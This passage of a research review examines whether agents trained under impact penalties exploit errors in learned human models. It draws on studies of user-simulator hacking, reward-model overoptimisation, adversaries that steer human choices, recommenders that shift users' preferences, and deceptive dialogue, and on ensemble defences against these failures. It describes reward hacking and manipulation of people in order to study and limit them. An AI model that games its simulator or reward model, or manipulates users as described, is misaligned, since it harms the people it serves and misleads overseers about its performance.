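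Suh and colleagues attribute the high training scores to optimising against a narrow range of behaviour specific to the simulator. The table gives some reason to doubt that the assistant trained with the role-player had found a trick that worked only on that simulator. If it had, it should have outscored the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator when both talked to the role-player. Instead, the second assistant did just as well (88.7 against 88.5), though it had never trained with the role-player. The scores don't rule out a trick, because two assistants can reach the same score in different ways. But a simpler explanation is that a cooperative user who writes tidy messages gave the assistant too little practice.

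Results from longer conversations support the same conclusion. The researchers compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator with one trained with a role-player that opened each conversation with a real user's message. When the role-player acted as the user, the difference between the two assistants stayed about the same however long the conversation lasted. When the fine-tuned simulator acted as the user, both assistants did worse in longer conversations, but the one trained with the role-player declined much more. It had never had to deal with follow-up messages like the simulator's, and its failure to transfer seems to accumulate over the turns.

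The simulator still had flaws after fine-tuning on real messages. It sometimes repeated its previous message, much as the Overcooked clones got stuck on one move, and the researchers had to add a rule that made it try again. Suh and colleagues also warn that, during training, an assistant may steer conversations away from anything in the recorded data, where the simulator becomes unrealistic and the assistant can exploit it. They list this as a limitation of the method and did not test it. Their assistant's good results with people and with the second fine-tuned simulator suggest that it hadn't steered conversations far from the recorded data, at least within five turns.

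### When more training makes the agent worse

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) report something closer to exploitation, which they call user-simulator hacking. Their agents act as customer-service staff who look up and change records in a database. The reward comes from comparing the database with the correct final version, so an agent cannot earn it by impressing a grader, but it can get the simulated customer to help. The simulator has a description of what the customer wants, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn to phrase its questions to draw out extra hints or more favourable replies.

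To investigate, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model against two versions of the same simulator, DeepSeek-V3.2, that differed only in temperature, which controls how randomly the simulator chooses words. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated customer gives much the same reply every time, while at 1.0 its replies vary. Training reward rose faster and higher with the more predictable customer.

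The researchers then tested the agents at different stages of training on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 playing the customer. When GPT-4.1 was the customer, the agent trained at low temperature improved on the retail tasks until about training step 600 or 700, then its score fell sharply. With DeepSeek-V3.2, its score stayed high. The agent trained at high temperature had received less reward in training, but with GPT-4.1 its score held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

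The higher training reward is weak evidence of exploitation on its own, because a predictable customer is easier to serve. The later fall is stronger evidence. If the agent's only problem were that it had never practised with GPT-4.1, it should have done poorly from the beginning. Instead it did fairly well and then got worse, while its results with the familiar simulator held up. Exploitation would produce this pattern, but so would gradually forgetting how to deal with any style of customer except one. Zeng and colleagues give no example of a phrase or tactic that earned the extra reward, so we can't tell from their experiment which explanation is right.

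This test didn't involve people either, because GPT-4.1 is another simulator. The lower score with it shows that the agent depended on DeepSeek-V3.2, but it doesn't show that real customers would have been worse off. The benefit of a higher temperature also fits the alternative explanation that Carroll and colleagues considered in Overcooked. Random variation in the partner helped, although it added no information about people.

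Many published scores come from tests in which the same model plays the user in both training and evaluation. The main result in *LOGIGEN*, a 79.5% success rate for the best agent, is one such score, because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer both times. Such a test would not have shown the low-temperature agent's decline. But Zeng and colleagues trained their main agents at the safer temperature of 1.0, so there is no particular reason to think this score is inflated in the same way.

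### How simulated customers differ from real ones

An agent could exploit the ways a simulator differs from people, even if no agent has done so yet. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured these differences between 31 simulators and 451 people. Both groups talked to the same customer-service agent about the same 165 airline and retail tasks, taken from an earlier version of the benchmark that Zeng and colleagues used. The people followed written instructions, for example to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle.

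The researchers combined six kinds of comparison into a score from 0 to 100, covering how users write, how they share information, how often the agent succeeds with them and how they rate it. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. It is a close relative of the simulator in *LOGIGEN*, which is another reason not to treat GPT-4.1 as the more humanlike of the two simulated customers in that experiment.

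The table compares people with GPT-4o, a widely used simulator that scored 71.2.

| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

These figures are approximate because the researchers detected most of the features with word lists and text patterns. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Newer GPT models tended to imitate people more realistically, but in other model families, more capable models were not reliably better at it.

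The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers than with people. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulated users who supply all the information at the start, go along with the agent's errors and never get properly frustrated. The success rates come from an automatic check of the database, but people judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check.

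When the agent did something wrong, some real customers complained that it was ridiculous, while simulated ones tended to politely suggest trying something else. For an impact penalty, this missing frustration matters more than the success rate. If a designer counts complaints or abandoned requests as part of an agent's impact, simulators like these would probably make the estimate too low, even before any training had pushed the agent towards actions whose effects they miss.

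Having the simulator rate the agent wouldn't correct this. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same questionnaire as the people who had held the conversations. On scales with three to five options, its ratings were 0.83 points higher than people's for willingness to use the agent again and 1.11 points higher for how human the agent seemed. It gave slightly lower ratings than people only on whether the agent had completed the task.

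One result seems to contradict Suh and colleagues. UserLM-8B, which its developers had also fine-tuned on real users' messages to chatbots, scored 62.0, well below GPT-4o. It sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent, and it put nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details into each message as people did. Distribution shift probably explains the low score, since the recorded users were chatting freely with an assistant, without a detailed script. Suh and colleagues had predicted that a simulator trained on such data would struggle with customer-service tasks. UserLM-8B is also fairly small. Training on real human data seems to make a simulator more realistic in situations like the recorded ones, but it may not help elsewhere.

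Zhou and colleagues' study shows how large the simulators' errors are before training begins. They didn't train any agents, so it shows neither exploitation nor a failure to transfer. Their comparison may also understate the errors, because the human participants were acting too. Someone who has really lost a suitcase may be much less patient than someone who has only read about it in instructions.

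### Quirks of the model and quirks of people

Suppose an agent is rewarded when customers accept its refund offers, and it discovers in training that a simulated customer accepts any offer that comes with a compliment. If this is an error in the simulator, compliments will increase the agent's reward in training but won't help much with real customers. It is worse if real people have the same weakness, because the agent will have learned to manipulate them.

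A simulated customer's quirks make an impact penalty unsafe only when real people don't share them. If the simulated customer hardly reacts to something and real customers hardly react either, the estimate of impact is right.

A psychology experiment gives some idea of how often the quirks are shared. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to steer people's choices. In the simplest task, a person repeatedly chooses one of two squares and sees a happy face for a reward or a sad face for none. Before each choice, the program (the adversary) decides which squares would give a reward. It tries to get the person to choose one particular square as often as possible, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it can't just assign more rewards to the target square.

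Training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too many trials, so Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a small neural network on the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. The network had only 10 internal units, according to their supplement. They then froze the network, trained the adversary on it by reinforcement learning, and tested the adversary on 157 new people.

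The adversary got the network to choose the target square 76.4% of the time and people to choose it 70% of the time. Both squares had the same number of rewards, so people responding only to that number would have chosen the target about 50% of the time. Of the 26.4 percentage points above an even split that the adversary gained with the network, 20 carried over to people, so most of the weakness it found in the network was also a weakness in people. Its main tactic was to assign rewards to the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square and so wouldn't see them. Dezfouli and colleagues also report that their adversaries succeeded in a test of self-control and in a game about sharing money.

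The adversary's exploitation of errors in the network accounts for at most the remaining 6.4 points. The optimizer's curse would predict a gap in this direction, since the adversary selected rewards for their large predicted effect on choices, and the real effect was smaller. But Dezfouli and colleagues point out that the 157 people came from a different group than the 484, which alone might explain the gap.

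They also ran a version in which they could compare the network with the process it had learned from. They generated data from 1,000 simulated learners, all following one simple rule, then trained a network on the data and an adversary on the network. The adversary achieved 73.8% with the network and 73.4% with the learners themselves. With plenty of data on a simple learner, it found hardly any errors in the network to exploit.

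The task probably explains much of the close agreement between the network and people. The adversary could only decide when each of two squares would give a reward, and the network had already learned from hundreds of people doing the same task under other reward schedules. An office assistant that can write anything to anyone has far more ways to reach situations the records don't cover.

The adversary also differed from an agent under an impact penalty because it was trained to have a large effect on people, and nothing in its training favoured effects that the network would miss. A closer analogue would reward the adversary for some other goal, such as keeping the total payout low, and subtract points for every choice that the network predicted the adversary had changed. Comparing real people who played with that adversary to a group that played without it would show how many changes the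 network had failed to predict.

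## Has a penalty based on a learned human model been tested?

The closest test so far involves a recommender system, a program that chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained recommenders with a penalty for changing what users like, and used a learned human model to estimate the change. (Micah Carroll was also the first author of the Overcooked study.)

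### A recommender that can change people's tastes

Carroll and colleagues simulated the users, because nobody can observe a real person's tastes directly to check an estimate of them. In the simulation, tastes and items are directions on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste, so it is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the exact opposite. At each step, the recommender shows a mixture of items, called a slate, and the user picks an item from it, favouring those close to their taste.

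Users' tastes also respond to what they see. After each slate, users expect future slates to contain more of whatever was most common in it, and their tastes drift towards what such slates would satisfy. Tastes start near 130° and drift mostly towards 80° if the recommender shows everything equally. But users near 270° choose less randomly and are easier to satisfy, so a recommender that plans ahead has an incentive to move them there.

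The human model was a neural network trained only on what a real company would have, the slates shown and the items chosen. There were 10,000 records of 10 steps each. From a user's history, the network estimates a probability distribution for the user's current taste $u$. A fixed formula then predicts the next choice:

$$P(x \mid s, u) \propto s(x)\, e^{\beta\, x^\top u}$$

$s(x)$ is the share of the slate made up of item $x$, and $\beta$ sets how consistently users pick what they like. The researchers trained the network by behaviour cloning on the recorded choices. To predict how a new recommender would affect people, they simulated interactions in which the recommender supplied each slate and the network supplied each choice.

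A recommender can't do nothing, since it has to show people something. Carroll and colleagues would have liked to compare its effects with how tastes would develop in someone who could see and absorb all the content there is. As a practical substitute, they used a recommender that shows a uniform mixture of everything, and called the resulting changes natural preference shifts. The distance from this baseline is

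$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{nat}}\big]$$

where $x_t$ is the item chosen at step $t$, $u_t^\pi$ is the user's taste under the recommender being judged, and $u_t^{\text{nat}}$ is the taste the same user would have had under the baseline. Suppose a recommender has moved a user to 270°, where they pick a perfectly matching item. Their engagement is 1. If their natural taste would have been 80°, the same item would have given −0.98, so this step adds 1.98 to the distance.

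The researchers also measured the distance from users' initial tastes, which corresponds to a starting-state baseline. They considered both baselines crude and used them together as a hedge. With equal weights, the penalised objective simplifies to the sum of engagement under current, natural and initial tastes. Dividing that sum by three gives ordinary engagement minus a third of each distance. These penalty weights can't go much higher, because if they added up to more than 1, the recommender would gain when users disliked what they chose.

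During training, the learned model took the place of the users in determining how much engagement the recommender earned, and it also supplied the estimates for the penalty. Carroll and colleagues then scored each trained recommender twice, once with the learned model and once with the ground-truth users, the simulated users that the model was supposed to predict. For comparison, they also trained recommenders directly on the ground-truth users.

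### How accurate were the estimates?

With the ground-truth users and no penalty, a recommender that planned ahead achieved engagement of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. It also increased the distance from users' natural tastes to 8.58, compared with 3.70. Adding the penalty cut this distance to 0.71. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, although Carroll and colleagues call the reduction slight.

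The table compares true and estimated shifts away from natural tastes for the recommenders that plan ahead. Each shift is engagement under current tastes minus engagement under natural tastes, calculated here from the engagement scores the paper reports. The total score is the penalised objective.

| Trained on | Penalty | True shift | Estimated shift | True total score | Estimated total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
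| Learned model | No | 8.23 | 5.01 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Learned model | Yes | 1.05 | 1.37 | 15.52 | 15.15 |
| Ground-truth users | No | 8.58 | 3.53 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Ground-truth users | Yes | 0.71 | 1.54 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

In the first row, the unpenalised recommender caused a large shift, and the model missed almost 40% of it. This recommender had nothing to gain from a low impact estimate, so the error isn't exploitation. The penalised recommender did have something to gain, but the model slightly overestimated its shift. If it had found a serious error in the model, the estimate would have been far too low.

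The model also correctly ranked both penalised recommenders well above both unpenalised ones, but it underestimated the difference between them. For the two recommenders trained on the learned model, the true shifts differ by 7.18 and the estimated shifts by 3.64, so the penalty distinguished between these two only about half as strongly as an accurate one would have.

Most of the error in the first row comes from the model's estimate of the unpenalised recommender's engagement under natural tastes, which was 1.48 when the true value was −1.83. Its estimate under current tastes was 6.49, close to the true 6.40. Its estimate for the same items under initial tastes was off by only 0.44, so the model probably predicted the items fairly well and got the natural tastes wrong. This is the wrong-baseline route from the example of Ana's office. The error is a little surprising, because half of the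 records came from a recommender that showed the baseline's uniform slate 80% of the time. But in a separate test, Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates of what users would have been like under another recommender were somewhat worse than their other estimates.

The estimates put the two penalised recommenders in the wrong order, although the paper says that they preserved the order of the policies. The learned human model gives a higher score to the recommender trained on it (15.15 against 14.87), while the ground-truth users give a higher score to the other (16.05 against 15.52). The estimated shifts are also in the wrong order. The optimizer's curse would produce this pattern.

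*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as safe if it never reverses the true ranking of two policies. By that strict standard, Carroll and colleagues' model is unsafe. The practical loss was small, about 0.5 points out of 16, and might not recur if the recommenders were retrained. The published standard errors, all below 0.1, are for averages over 1,000 simulated trajectories, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

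### Why the recommender had little to exploit

The recommender could choose from only six slates, all of which appear in the model's training records. It could reach unfamiliar situations only by combining these slates in unusual ways.

Some combinations were unusual enough to cause errors. The half of the records that didn't favour the uniform slate came from a recommender that picked at random from 72 slates at each step, so it would hardly ever have pushed a user in one direction ten times in a row. This may be why the model underestimated the effects of the unpenalised recommender trained on the ground-truth users. It predicted engagement of 5.58 when the true value was 7.49, and it predicted less than half of the shift.

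That recommender can illustrate an agent that learns from people's real reactions while a less accurate model judges its impact. Carroll and colleagues didn't train an agent with this combination, but their scores allow a rough calculation. Adding the recommender's true engagement to its estimated scores for natural and initial tastes gives a mixed score of 10.82, compared with 14.73 for its penalised counterpart. The mixed score would still have correctly favoured the penalised recommender, but by 3.9 points instead of the true 9.7. A recommender trained directly on the mixed score might have learned a policy worse than either.

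The search was also weak. Training took less than 30 minutes on a laptop, using a small network. This experiment doesn't show whether a longer search would have found more.

The researchers also gave the human model the correct formula for how tastes lead to choices. When they gave it a somewhat wrong formula instead, its predictions stayed close to the best possible ones, though they got worse as the error in the formula grew. They ran this check only on recorded behaviour and did not train a recommender against the faulty model. The problem is harder with real users, because different tastes can lead to exactly the same choices. A company could check whether its model predicts clicks, but it would have no direct way to discover that the model had estimated a shift of 8.23 as 5.01.

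Finally, the part of the penalty based on distance from users' starting tastes was easy to get right. All the users started with similar tastes, so this part depended little on predicting how people change. It discouraged the recommender from moving users to 270° even though the model had misjudged their natural tastes. If people's habits were changing quickly for other reasons, a designer would want to give the starting-state baseline less weight, and would lose some of this protection.

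The experiment is good evidence that a rough human model can be accurate enough for a penalty to work in a simple setting. It provides little evidence about what a stronger agent would do with more freedom, and none of its data comes from real people.

### How other side-effect experiments represent people

Most other experiments on side effects give the agent its knowledge of other people instead of making it learn from data. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward an agent for leaving the world in a state that is good for others. When the agent finishes in state $s'$, it receives an extra

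$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$$

where $V(s')$ is how well somebody could do from that state, $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ describes them correctly, and $\alpha_2$ is how much the agent cares.

One of their experiments uses a related reward for agents that act at the same time. Two agents need the same key to enter a factory. If the first agent gives the second no weight, it leaves with the key and the second scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so the first returns it whenever the weight exceeds 1/90. The second agent follows a fixed policy and the first knows what it wants, so the estimated effect on the second agent is correct and there is no error to exploit. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they haven't addressed where a realistic distribution would come from, and warn that a wrong one may lead designers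 to believe a policy protects people's wellbeing when it doesn't.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, avoid this problem by having the agent judge another's situation from its own experience. Their gridworld is based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen into it. The agent can get trapped in a vat too, so it learns that being trapped is bad, and it applies the same values to the trapped person. It rescued the person in more than 99% of runs in each version of the task that had someone to rescue. But the person never moves, so the agent doesn't have to predict anyone's behaviour.

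The results also show that a side-effect penalty can count a rescue as damage. In one version, the vat with the person in it stood on the shortest route to the goal. An agent with no penalty freed the person 98.7% of the time by smashing the vat to get past. With only a side-effect penalty added, it freed them 0.3% of the time.

### A robot with the wrong idea of what people can see

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) comes closer to testing a wrong human model. It studies side effects on people's beliefs, such as when someone doesn't know their dishes have been moved. In its simulated kitchen, a robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then a human comes in. The robot gets extra reward if the human can do their task easily. The human can't see inside closed cupboards. The researchers wrote the human's possible policies by hand.

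For comparison, they also trained a robot whose human model wrongly assumed that the human could see everything. In one test, the floor is wet and a warning sign stands in the robot's way. With the right model, the robot walks around the sign and loses 2 points. With the wrong model, it knocks the sign over because, according to that model, the human can see the wet floor and doesn't need a sign. The human then slips and loses 10 points, which the robot's model doesn't predict.

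This robot exploits an error in the broad sense that it scores well because its model of the human is wrong. But a robot that gives no weight to the human takes the same route, so the wrong model only removed the protection and didn't give the robot a reason to cause the harm.

In another test, the wrong model made the robot's behaviour worse. The robot put everything in whichever cupboard would be most convenient for a human who knew where things were. The real human looked in the old place first and lost 1 point. The robot with no concern for the human happened to leave the needed utensils where they belonged, so the human lost nothing. The tests are small, hand-built examples, and Klassen and colleagues chose the error in advance, so the tests don't show that an agent would find errors in a model learned from data.

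In one test, their correct robot also had a slightly wrong model of the human. It expected the human to check a second cupboard if the first was empty, but this human gave up after one. The error did no harm because the robot had put everything back in its original place. Putting things back is safe under many different models of what people would do, but an agent can do it only if its task lets it undo its changes.

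An earlier workshop paper, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (2022), suggests how a robot might build its own human model. The robot would imagine many possible human goals, use reinforcement learning to work out how to achieve each one from the human's position, and treat the results as predictions of what the human would do. These predictions would assume that people are good at getting what they want, so they would miss a person who gives up after checking one cupboard.

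### Work from 2025 and 2026

No study found so far directly demonstrates an agent exploiting a learned human model under an impact penalty. Several recent papers each study only one or two of the necessary elements.

*MAGIC* (2026) uses a learned model to compare the future that follows an agent's action with futures in which it acted differently. The score for the action's effect comes from the difference in what happens to the agent's teammates. This is very similar to comparing an action branch with a baseline branch, but the teammates are other AI agents and the score isn't an impact penalty. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), a recommender trains on a learned model of users and gets the highest total reward of the methods compared, as measured by that same model. The paper describes the model as a useful proxy and not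 an oracle. The recommender isn't penalized for changing users, and a high score from the model it trained on wouldn't reveal whether it had exploited the model's errors, as the studies of user simulators showed.

Two other papers study harm to third parties, but neither uses a human model in a penalty. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) trains an assistant to help one agent in a gridworld, and measures only afterwards whether it has reduced a bystander's ability to affect the world. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) penalises language-model agents for doing favours that harm an absent team. On favours designed as traps, the penalty cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of favours granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. This shows that a side-effect penalty can influence language-model agents, but this penalty was based on harm to the absent team, not on a predicted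 human reaction.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose limits on how far an AI system may change a person's preferences and beliefs over time. They sketch the mathematics but do not test it, and they acknowledge that the system would have to infer both preferences and beliefs from behaviour. They also discuss a later, more cautious criterion by Carroll and others, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran expect that a system following this criterion would often do nothing.

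The most relevant recent experiment is in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Language models played roles such as a seller persuading a buyer to visit a house, and another language model estimated what the buyer believed after each message. The researchers compared these estimates with the facts about the house and used the mismatch to train the speaker to deceive less. They report 77.6% less deception than in other instruction-tuned models.

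This resembles an impact penalty on a person's beliefs, but it compares those beliefs with the truth, so nobody has to predict what the buyer would have believed if the seller had said nothing. That removes errors in the baseline branch, but errors in the action branch remain because the penalty depends on a model's estimate of what a listener believes. Abdulhai and colleagues found that their measure agreed with human judgments of deception better than the four alternatives they tested. This is reassuring about ordinary conversations, but the agreement may not hold once training has changed how the seller talks. For example, if the model rarely detects when a true statement leaves people with a false impression, training could teach the seller to mislead buyers with such statements.

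## Do ensembles and uncertainty penalties stop the exploitation?

Designers usually can't tell where a human model is wrong, but they can train an ensemble of several models and see where the predictions differ. If one member underestimates a plan's impact, another may get it right.

### Combining five human models

Suppose Ana's company trains five human models on records from different offices. All five correctly predict that she reviews 20 reports a week without the assistant and 18 when it handles her messages (plan A). For plan B, they predict 19, 18, 19, 12 and 7 reviews, while the true number is 5. They disagree because only the last two models' training records included people with automatic summaries.

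To compute the penalty, the simulation runs both branches in one model, takes the distance between them, and repeats this for the other models. The designer then combines the distances with some rule $C$:

$$\hat d = C\big(|\hat b_1 - \hat a_1|,\ \dots,\ |\hat b_5 - \hat a_5|\big)$$

where $\hat b_i$ and $\hat a_i$ are model $i$'s predictions in the baseline branch and the action branch. The distances are 1, 2, 1, 8 and 13 for plan B, and 2 in every model for plan A.

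Averaging the predictions before taking the distance can hide an impact. Suppose one model predicts that a new reporting template would cut Ana's reviews to 10, and another predicts that it would raise them to 30. The average prediction is 20, the same as the baseline, so the measured impact is zero even though both models predict a change of 10. This happens whenever models disagree about the direction of a change. For plan B, averaging first makes no difference because all five models predict a fall.

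Both branches also have to come from the same model, so that any error common to both cancels. If one model always overstates Ana's reviews by 3, comparing its baseline with an accurate model's prediction for plan A would give a distance of 5 instead of 2.

| Rule for combining | Impact of plan B | Score of plan B | Score of plan A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 | 12 | 8 | B |
| Mean | 5 | 9 | 8 | B |
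| Mean plus one standard deviation | 9.8 | 4.2 | 8 | A |
| Maximum | 13 | 1 | 8 | A |

The true impact is 15, so even the maximum is too low, but any estimate above 6 is enough to make plan B lose.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) warn that a mean gives no protection if a single member is badly wrong. Their models predict reward, and one member's score can be enormous. The danger is smaller for impact, because an estimate can't fall below zero. If four models correctly estimate plan B's impact at 15 and the fifth estimates it at 0, the mean is still 12. The mean fails in Ana's case because three of the five models are wrong.

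Adding the standard deviation to the mean impact estimate can make the agent prefer a plan that every model rates as harmful over one that a model rates as harmless. If four models estimate one plan's impact at 10 and a fifth estimates it at 0, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 4, so the penalty is 12. If all five estimate another plan's impact at 10, the standard deviation is 0 and the penalty is only 10, so the agent would prefer that plan.

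Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule without this flaw. Rewritten for impact, it is

$$\hat d = \beta \ln\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\hat d_i/\beta}\Big)$$

where $K$ is the number of models and $\beta$ sets how cautious the rule is. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the maximum. For plan B, the result is 7.5 with $\beta = 5$ and 11.4 with $\beta = 1$. A common shortcut adds a multiple of the variance to the mean instead. With the multiple that corresponds to $\beta = 1$, the shortcut gives 16.4, more than any of the five models estimates. The variance is also hard to measure with so few models. Hahami and colleagues put its typical error at about 71% for an ensemble of five.

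Using the highest impact estimate from several models works very well if their errors are independent. In an earlier example, a model wrongly estimated zero impact for 1 plan in 100, so an agent that searched 100 plans had a 63% chance of finding such an error. If five models each make this error independently, all five are wrong about only 1 plan in 10 billion, and the agent would have to search 10 billion plans to have the same chance of finding one. But if a tenth of the errors are common to all five models, the agent would only have to search 1,000 plans.

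Now suppose that none of the five models has learned from anyone with summaries, and they predict 19, 18, 19, 18 and 19 reviews. The largest distance is 2, so plan B scores at least 12 under every rule in the table, and the assistant chooses it. Using the maximum distance protects Ana only if at least one model is roughly right about her. The pessimistic imitator, which uses the lowest probability that any plausible model gives an action, has the same limitation.

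### Penalising the uncertainty itself

Offline reinforcement learning faces a similar problem. The agent learns only from recorded data, often by training inside a model of the environment built from that data. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained simulated walking robots this way. Without safeguards, the robots did well at first, but in three of the four tasks their real performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of training. Kidambi and colleagues take this as a sign that the robots were over-exploiting the model.

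Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract an estimate of the model's error from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \kappa\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ estimates how wrong the model may be about what follows action $a$ in state $s$, and $\kappa$ is a weight. Yu and colleagues prove that if $u$ is at least as large as the model's true error in every state and for every action, and $\kappa$ is large enough, then the penalised total is never higher than the total the agent would really earn. The trained policy $\hat\pi$ also satisfies

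$$\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi \big\{\eta(\pi) - 2\kappa\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big\}$$

where $\eta$ is real expected reward and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the uncertainty that policy $\pi$ accumulates in the simulation. The agent therefore does almost as well as the best policy that stays where the model is reliable.

A similar argument works for an impact penalty. Let $u$ be at least as large as the error in a plan's estimated impact, and let the agent maximise $r - \lambda(\hat d + u)$. Doing nothing scores zero, so the agent picks another plan only if its score is at least zero. It follows that

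$$d \le \hat d + u \le \frac{r}{\lambda}$$

With such a bound, raising $\lambda$ limits the true impact. If $\lambda$ is 5 and no plan earns more than 14, the agent can't change Ana's work by more than 2.8 reviews a week. Without $u$, a higher $\lambda$ multiplies the errors along with the impact.

The value of $u$ has to cover mistakes in both branches. Suppose Ana reviews between 0 and 20 reports a week, and the model's probability for any outcome could be off by 5 percentage points. The model's predicted average number of reviews could then be off by one in each branch, so $u$ must be 2. This lowers Plan A's score modestly, from 8 to 6.

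However, the bound must hold for every plan the agent might find, including plans unlike anything in the records. Yu and colleagues assume such a bound in their proof but don't have one in practice. Their experiments instead use the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts, which they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. The penalised agent still did better on average than the same kind of agent without the penalty on 11 of 12 sets of recorded robot movements.

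MOReL divides pairs of states and actions into known and unknown. A pair counts as known if the designer can guarantee that the model's error for it is below a limit $\alpha$. If the simulated agent tries an unknown pair, the simulation ends and the agent receives a large negative reward. In the experiments, a pair counted as unknown when any two of four models differed by more than a set threshold. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes ending the simulation this way as the main difference from MOPO, which lets an agent take a few risky steps, with a penalty, and carry on.

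Even the guarantee for known situations requires a very accurate model. Ignoring errors about the starting state, a policy's simulated value can exceed its real value by up to $2\gamma R\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R$ is the largest reward per step and $\gamma$ is the discount. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, this bound is $7.6R$, while the highest possible value is $20R$. The gaps measured in the robot experiments were much smaller, and simulated performance never substantially exceeded real performance.

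Ana's company could apply the same idea to its five models. Their estimates for plan B range from 1 to 13, so with a threshold of 3, plan B counts as unknown. The company has to apply the large penalty to the plan itself rather than copy the halt into both branches, because the comparison cancels any cautious fallback that the branches share. But if all five models predict 18 or 19 reviews, their estimates differ by only 1, and plan B counts as known.

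### Evidence from reward models

Most experiments on ensembles as a defence against exploitation involve reward models, networks that predict how highly people would rate a language model's answers. A language model trained against a reward model can learn to produce answers that score well but that people wouldn't like.

Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters so that they could measure the true score. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on its judgements. In one version, they flipped a quarter of these judgements at random because real raters often disagree.

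When the program generated up to 12,500 answers and kept the one with the highest score, using either the lowest of the five scores or their mean minus a multiple of their variance prevented any decline in the true score. Using the mean alone didn't prevent a decline in the version with flipped judgements. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

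Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed. With flipped judgements, the variance rose about 2.5 times when the language model trained on the mean, but by only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. So without the penalty, training moved the language model towards answers that the reward models scored differently. An agent might similarly move towards plans that human models disagree about.

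The five reward models in that study started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether more varied models would help. The researchers pretrained five networks with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times on human judgements, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data, but they disagreed about answers chosen to score highly on one of them, especially when the models being compared came from different pretraining runs.

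The ensembles of separately pretrained reward models did best. In one summarising task, the program picked the highest-scoring of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared it with the original language model's summary. The picked summaries won 85.3% of comparisons when a single reward model did the scoring, 87.3% when an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining did, and 90% when the members were pretrained separately. The rule for combining scores made little difference, and taking the mean was usually the best or close to it.

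But some errors remained in every ensemble. About 8% of the answers in the human data were lists, but language models trained with the ensemble to be helpful used lists in roughly half of their answers. Summaries doubled in length and contained more text copied from the original. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. All the reward models gave higher scores to answers with these features, so combining their scores didn't help.

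Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the line between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members extrapolate in the same way. Human models could fail like this too. Five models trained on the same records might all predict the same average in an unfamiliar situation, and all five would then estimate zero impact, with no disagreement between them.

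### When the models are wrong together

Ensembles are still the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no calculation on the members' scores alone can reveal an error that they all share. If the true value were higher by some amount and every model's error were lower by the same amount, the models' estimates would not change. Predictions of 19, 18, 19, 18 and 19 are equally compatible with a true figure of 19 and a true figure of 5, so the designer needs information from outside the ensemble to tell which is correct.

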